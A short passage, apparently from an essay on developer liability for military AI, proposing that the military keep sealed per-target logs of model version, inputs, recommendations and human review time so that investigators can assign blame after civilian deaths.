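Before supplying a model, a developer could make proof easier by insisting that the military keep better records. For each target, the military could keep a sealed log of which version of the model ran, what data it received, what it recommended and how long a person spent reviewing the recommendation. The developer would not have to see the log, but an investigator or judge with a security clearance could open it after a strike that killed civilians. The evidence in it could either implicate the company or clear it.
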